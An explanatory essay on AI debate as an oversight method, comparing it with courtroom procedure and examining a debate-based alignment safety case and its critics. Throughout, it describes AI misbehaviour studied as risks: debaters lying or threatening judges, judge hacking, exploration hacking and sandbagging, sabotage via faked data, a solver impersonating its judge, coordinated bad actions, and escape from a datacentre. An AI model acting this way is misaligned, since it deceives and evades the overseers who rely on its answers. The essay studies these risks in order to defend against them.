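Under the 2018 proposal, judges would rule against any debater they caught lying. Michael and colleagues did not require this, because honest debaters make mistakes and a judge can't always tell who has lied. Their judges usually punished obvious lies anyway. In 8% of the failed debates, the honest debater had said something false and the opponent had exposed it. At least one honest debater lied on purpose, thinking it would help. A rule that punished every exposed falsehood would sometimes have led judges to the wrong answer.

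Penalties also affect people and models differently. Fear of prison may keep a witness honest even if he would probably get away with lying. But when a model wins a debate with a lie that the judge misses, training reinforces the lie.

Suppose a debater wins half its debates when it is honest. When it lies, the judge notices one time in five and rules against it, but otherwise it wins 70% of the time. Lying then wins 56% of debates, so training will encourage it. An extra penalty of more than 0.3 of a win for each exposed lie would reverse this. But the penalty would also fall on honest debaters who made mistakes, and nobody would impose it once training had ended.

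Debaters might also try to influence the judge with promises or threats. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* points out that these can work even if they aren't genuine, as long as the judge believes them. In court, bribing or threatening a juror is a crime, but an AI debater that does the same to its judge may win the debate.

### Evidence from someone else

Most of what a jury hears about the facts comes from witnesses and documents. The lawyers may choose and arrange this evidence, but they don't testify. In a debate that consists only of the debaters' own text, everything the judge reads comes from someone who is trying to win. Certified quotations, and programs that the judge can run, partly fill this gap.

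Court witnesses are less independent than this comparison suggests. *Adversary pretrial procedures and testimonial evidence effects* reports two studies in which witnesses spoke to a lawyer for one side before testifying. The witnesses tended to slant their testimony towards the lawyer's client, and this influenced the people who judged the case. Less manipulative lawyers often got testimony that hurt their own side. Damaska explains that a witness may unconsciously fill gaps in his memory with what the lawyer seems to expect, and later believe that he saw it.

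A quotation from a document written before the dispute has an advantage here, because no debater can influence what the document says. But AI debaters may increasingly argue about reports and records that other copies of the same model produced. In the rat study, page 43 would be weaker evidence if the AI system defending the analysis had also written it. The laboratory's original dosing records would be better evidence.

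### The same judge thousands of times

Jurors usually hear one trial, and lawyers can learn what persuades a particular judge only slowly, over a limited number of cases. A model in training can receive thousands of verdicts from the same judge and change a little after each one, so it can learn to exploit the judge's flaws (judge hacking). Courts therefore provide little evidence about whether a judge can withstand this kind of pressure.

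Michael and colleagues recommend continuing to check an AI judge against human judgements, especially on new subjects and as the debaters improve. These checks would be a little like bringing in a new jury. They could correct errors that only the AI judge makes, but not errors that the human judges share.

### Fairness to the accused

Criminal courts try to avoid convicting innocent people, even if that means making more mistakes overall. Suppose 80 of 100 defendants are guilty. One court convicts eight innocent people and acquits four guilty ones, which makes 12 mistakes. A more cautious court convicts two innocent people and acquits 20 guilty ones, which makes 22. Many people would prefer the cautious court, even though it is wrong nearly twice as often. Damaska uses this distinction to criticise the 1972 experiment, because a procedure that counteracts an expectation of guilt should reduce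 false convictions but may not reduce mistakes overall.

Researchers usually judge AI debate by its overall accuracy. An overseer might also consider some mistakes worse than others, since approving a faulty safety analysis can do more harm than asking for a sound one to be redone. She could then require greater confidence before approving one, whether she relied on a debate or a neutral appraisal.

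People also value trials for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. *Procedure and Outcome Effects on Reactions to Adjudicated Resolution of Conflicts* describes an experiment in which researchers led 111 students to believe they had been charged with something they knew they hadn't done. The students considered adversarial procedure fairer than the alternative. Perceived fairness is a good reason for a court to let defendants choose how to present their case, but it doesn't show that debate would help an overseer find out whether a program works.

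### Which criticisms of courts apply to AI

Michael and colleagues also consider common criticisms of adversarial courts. A skilled lawyer can win a weak case, and American prosecutors often have more money and better access to evidence than the defence. Lawyers may distort the facts or keep evidence secret to surprise the other side. Trials can be so long and expensive that people accept plea bargains against their own interests.

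Using the same model on both sides, with equal resources, would remove differences in skill and access to information. In the earlier measurement example, if one side had 20 measurements and the other had five, the midpoint of their best evidence would favour the side with more by about 0.06 units, roughly the typical error when both sides share ten measurements. Irving and colleagues make the same point about skill, but note that speaking first or second could still give one debater an advantage. They suggest having both debaters make their statements at the same time, though this might be harder for the models to learn.

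AI debaters have another advantage over lawyers. According to *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), arguing for one side distorts lawyers' own view of the evidence. A developer can begin each debate with a copy of the model that has never argued for either side.

Michael and colleagues also say that long debates are much more practical between AI systems than between people in a courtroom. This is true of producing the arguments, but a human judge's time still costs as much as before. Long debates can also help the wrong side, since AI systems persuade people partly by making many claims.

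The strongest reply from defenders of debate concerns the inquisitorial alternative. An AI system could replace a neutral judge only if its developers had trained it to seek the truth, and developers are considering debate because they don't know how to do that reliably. This is a serious objection to trusting a neutral AI investigator that is more capable than its overseers, but a less convincing reason never to use one. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, critics trained neither to seek the truth nor to win still helped some weaker judges.

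Debate also needs a neutral judge. Its advantage is that the judge can be a person or a weaker AI model, whose honesty is easier to check, although a weaker judge is easier to fool. Michael and colleagues leave open whether weighing two opposing accounts of the facts will lead to the truth when both debaters argue as well as possible.

Overseers can combine the two procedures. Botelho explains that American federal courts can appoint their own expert in addition to those hired by the parties. The official with the rat study could similarly ask a separate AI system to assess the statistical assumption and let both debaters challenge its report. The debaters would then have to respond to evidence that neither had chosen, and she wouldn't need to assume that the separate system was neutral.

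## A safety case resting on debate, and its critics

A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Several AI companies have promised to write safety cases, or something like them, for future systems that pass certain capability thresholds. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) worked out what a company might argue about a model it had trained by debate. They call their case a sketch because much of the evidence doesn't exist yet, and they don't think anyone could make a strong case like this with current techniques.

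In the sketch, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman model for its own AI research. One copy discusses ideas with the staff but can't run code. Another works in a datacentre with no outside connection. The staff send it a question, and in perhaps 12 hours it does what would take people a week or two and returns something like a research paper. The staff then reset the datacentre. The main danger is sabotage, such as faked data or a misleading experiment, and the staff may be no better at spotting it than the official is at judging the rat study.

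The company has to defend four claims:

1. The debate game rewards honesty, so a model that plays it almost as well as possible gives few wrong answers.
2. Training has taught the model to play that well.
3. The model stays about as honest once the company is using it.
4. The errors that remain can't add up to a disaster.

All four claims have to hold. If they were independent and the company were 90% sure of each, it could be only 66% sure of the whole argument. Honesty here means giving correct answers, so an innocent mistake counts against the model as much as a lie.

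### Does the game reward honesty?

The company can't check most of the model's answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure that nobody could run in practice. The procedure would include a tree of every possible argument and counterargument about a question, and a simulated human judge would assess each end point. A real debate follows only one path through this tree. The first claim holds if debate gives nearly the same answers as the full procedure and those answers are true.

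Obfuscated arguments are the main threat to the first condition. The full procedure would find the flawed step, but real debaters might not. The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate to prevent this. A company that had cited the protocol's main theorem in 2025, before other researchers found the error in it, would have had a gap in its safety case. Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of both the protocol and the safety case, said in a 2026 interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that there was still no good solution to obfuscated arguments.

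Prover-estimator debate also gives no answer when an argument isn't stable enough. This is safe, but a research assistant that declined most questions wouldn't be very useful.

The full procedure could itself give false answers. Some truths may have no step-by-step argument behind them, as when an experienced researcher senses that an experiment won't work. A debater could also use one word in two senses. In the rat study, one branch of the argument might establish that there were 160 "subjects", meaning pups, and another that the researchers assigned the "subjects", meaning mothers, at random. A judge who sees only the end point of one branch would find nothing wrong with it. Questioning an earlier copy of the debater might expose the switch, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include this.

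The human judges may also make systematic mistakes. The company could measure these in trial debates about questions with known answers, though people may err differently on questions whose answers are unknown. A model would have to stand in for the human judges most of the time, and it could misrepresent their judgments, possibly to help the model being trained. Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case.

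### Has training found the best play?

To support the second claim, the company would need a proof that models with realistic computing power can play the game nearly perfectly, and evidence that training has found such models. The company can see when rewards stop rising, but this may mean that a model is stuck or deliberately underperforming rather than playing nearly perfectly.

Exploration hacking is when a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces that strategy. Suppose a debater could win more often by pointing out a kind of hidden flaw in research papers, but aims to keep people from learning to look for it. If the debater never mentions the flaw, the judge can't reward it for doing so. To the company, the debater would appear to have finished learning.

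The sketch therefore requires what Buhl and colleagues call an exploration guarantee, evidence that the model isn't passing up much reward. They don't know how to get one and describe this as a major gap. One of their ideas is to freeze Alice, who argues for the answer, and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, she was probably not holding back. The test seems less informative if Bob is a copy of the same model, since he may have the same reasons to hold back.

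They still think this problem is easier than proving that a model isn't scheming, because forgone reward is a fairly definite quantity, while scheming is hard to define. But thorough exploration makes a model safer only if the judge is good. In Google DeepMind's training runs without a critic, the solver discovered that it could earn rewards by posing as the judge, and more exploration would have helped it find such tricks sooner.

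Those experiments also show that debate training is far from a very low error rate. Even at its best with a critic, the solver got about a quarter of new problems wrong. Most of these were presumably problems it couldn't solve, but under the sketch's definition of honesty they all count as errors.

### Training that never stops

A model can behave well during training and differently afterwards, either because its new tasks are unfamiliar or because it was only pretending. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving gave an example of the first cause. Around 2022, his team at DeepMind had a model called Sparrow that answered factual questions and was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks. After the team also trained it to write poetry, it still avoided racism in its answers but would write horribly racist poems.

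To support the third claim, the company would keep training the model while using it. Each answer or action would go to a debate on a question such as whether it was the right next step, and the company would regularly retrain the model on the verdicts. A model that drifted towards dishonesty would then lose reward, just as it would have in training. This step of the argument fails if retraining comes too late or if the model can interfere with it.

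Retraining can correct a habit, but it can't undo an action. Buhl and colleagues therefore limit their case to low-stakes settings, where a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage. Their estimate of the total loss over $T$ decisions grows in proportion to

$$\rho k\sqrt{T}+\rho\varepsilon' T,$$

where $\rho$ is the most that one decision can cost, $k$ is the number of decisions between rounds of retraining, and $\varepsilon'$ is the error rate that remains after debate training. The first term is the cost of correcting the model as it goes along, and it only doubles when the number of decisions quadruples. The second term covers errors that debate doesn't remove, so it grows as fast as the number of decisions. Both are proportional to $\rho$, and neither is any comfort if a single decision could cost everything.

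### One bad action or ten

The fourth claim depends on how many bad actions a disaster would take. Suppose the model takes 1,000 actions in a run and 0.1% of its actions are bad. On average it takes one bad action per run, which might waste a researcher's afternoon. If bad actions occur independently, the chance of at least one in a run is

$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx 63\%,$$

while the chance of ten or more is about one in nine million. The company could live with this error rate if successful sabotage required ten bad actions. If one were enough, it should expect a disaster in most runs, and keeping the risk below 1% per run would require an error rate of about one in 100,000.

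But a model that wanted to do harm would have no reason to spread its bad actions at random. Over 100 runs, the same average rate allows 100 bad actions, which is enough for ten in each of ten runs. The company therefore needs to limit the errors in every run, not just the average. To guard against this danger, Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error does as much harm as possible, and they have the staff reset the datacentre so that one run can't continue sabotage begun in another. Copies of the same model might still coordinate without any contact, since each can predict what the others will do.

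As an extra check on the finished paper, a version of the model trained for this purpose debates it several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every debate. If a false paper had a 20% chance of passing each of five independent debates, it would pass all five about three times in 10,000. A sound paper with a 95% chance of passing each debate would pass all five only 77% of the time. Repeating the debate does not help catch a flaw that the judge always misses. The debates might also pass a paper that misleads people with true statements, because they test whether any of its claims are false.

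The hardest step to defend may be the company's estimate of how many bad actions a superhuman saboteur would need. That number could fall as the model improves during use. The case covers only a model confined to a datacentre. An AI system that could move money or control equipment might need only one bad action, and Buhl and colleagues say their argument would then fail. They hope that early systems in low-stakes settings can do the research needed to make later ones safe.

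### How far ahead can the debaters be?

The sketch assumes that the model isn't extremely superhuman. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, by four researchers at MIT, estimates how well oversight works as the gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen model grows. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to thwart oversight and the other tries to prevent this. In debate, the judge is the overseer.

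The researchers gave each model an Elo rating for each role and compared these ratings with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two models' answers. On this scale, a gap of 400 points means people should prefer the higher-rated model's answer about ten times out of eleven.

They then calculated the chance of successfully overseeing a model 400 points above the first trusted overseer. The overseer could work in stages, checking a slightly stronger model that would then check the next one.

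| Game | What the overseer has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the secret enemy in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Notice a fault that a model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The chances of successful oversight fall further when the overseen system is stronger. Adding intermediate models helps only up to a point, because every stage of oversight has to succeed. In one of the study's examples, the overseer would have a 200-point advantage over a system of equal general ability, but the system it oversees is 500 points more capable, so the overseer is 300 points behind in the game. Direct oversight succeeds 15% of the time. With one model in between, each of the two stages succeeds 43% of the time, and both succeed 18% of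 the time. With two models in between, each stage succeeds 55% of the time, but all three succeed only 16% of the time.

Debate did best because stronger models were better judges but no better at winning as debaters. This held on three of the four sets of questions, while on the fourth neither role improved much. The researchers find this pattern promising. But a judge who chose between the two debaters at random would be right half the time, so debate's result of 51.7% is barely better than chance, and its lead over the other games may largely reflect this easier choice. The study compares oversight with American nuclear safety rules, which limit the chance of damage to a reactor's core to less than one in 10,000 per year.

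The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old. The finding that ability doesn't help debaters is the most likely to be out of date, since later models have been more persuasive than championship debaters. Chatbot Arena ratings also partly measure what people like rather than what a model can do. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to current systems, though there is little reason to expect a wider gap to make oversight easier.

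#### What the judge must already understand

An older objection is that a judge may lack the concepts needed to understand the truth. One critic imagined a time traveller who has to convince someone in 1800 that he played a video game that morning, while an equally able opponent denies it. The traveller would have to explain electricity, computers and the internet, none of which his listener could check.

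Another researcher replied that the listener only has to find the traveller's account of electricity more plausible than his opponent's, not understand electricity fully. The debate can concentrate on whichever part the opponent disputes. If she can follow each step, a debate can in principle lead her through an explanation far too long for her to read.

The critic accepted most of this but raised a harder case, in which current physics is fundamentally wrong and both debaters know it. The dishonest debater can argue from what the judge already believes, while the honest one has to teach her a new theory before she loses patience. The reply was that the honest debater can start by showing where the accepted theory fails and then introduce the new one gradually. The two finally agreed that debate's success depends on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, as the 2018 proposal assumed.

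The reply works well for the rat study, because the official knows that brothers and sisters tend to be alike, even though she has never heard of experimental units. The reply is less convincing for the listener in 1800, because her sense of what is plausible misleads her. The juries that started with false beliefs about recent science had a mild version of this problem. In the safety case, this is another way for human input to fail.

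### Yudkowsky and Irving

In August 2026, Irving debated these questions for 90 minutes with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about superhuman AI for more than two decades. Irving was by then chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation that works on aligning such systems. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), they began by naming beliefs that the other might reject, and used the height of a hand to show how strongly they disagreed. Yudkowsky said that neither current human institutions nor anything close to them could align superhuman AI. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

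Yudkowsky's point is a serious problem for the safety case even if the mathematics of debate is sound. A company would have to collect good human judgements, keep retraining, reset the datacentre every time, and withhold a valuable model when any of the evidence was missing. Buhl and colleagues recognise part of this problem and suggest that outsiders regularly check that the company follows its own procedure.

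Irving is optimistic, but he told 80,000 Hours that no method people are using is certain to work at scale, and that it was already time to slow down AI development. He is also wary of assuming that models will keep behaving well once they surpass human ability, because all the evidence comes from models that haven't.

He wants two other kinds of evidence. One is a proof that an oversight method succeeds or fails in a simplified mathematical model of a superhuman system. The other is a small experiment, designed to reproduce an expected obstacle such as obfuscated arguments, in which one training method overcomes the obstacle and another doesn't. AI companies could then try the successful method on their own models. Neither kind of evidence would settle Yudkowsky's doubt about institutions, since a company can ignore a good method.

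Irving considers current debates between models a poor guide to superhuman ones. People can argue for hours, but he says models lose accuracy after a couple of exchanges. This may be why rebuttals added so little in most of the experiments. If he is right, those results don't show that rebuttals will be useless to stronger debaters, but debate's successes so far are equally uncertain evidence of how well it will work with stronger debaters.

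One researcher also objects that a debater able to plan how to win would probably think of breaking out of the debate, and considers this objection similar to Yudkowsky's. Better rules of argument can't prevent that. The safety case treats escape from the datacentre as a separate danger that needs its own argument, and relies on isolation and on the model being only slightly superhuman.

Paul Christiano, another co-author of the 2018 proposal, also doubts current methods. Patel reported in *Paul Christiano* (November 2026) that Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope, in Patel's summary, is that AI systems will find the solution themselves while AI progress is accelerating. People would then have to judge alignment research written by the systems they were trying to align, the task for which Buhl and colleagues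 designed their safety case.
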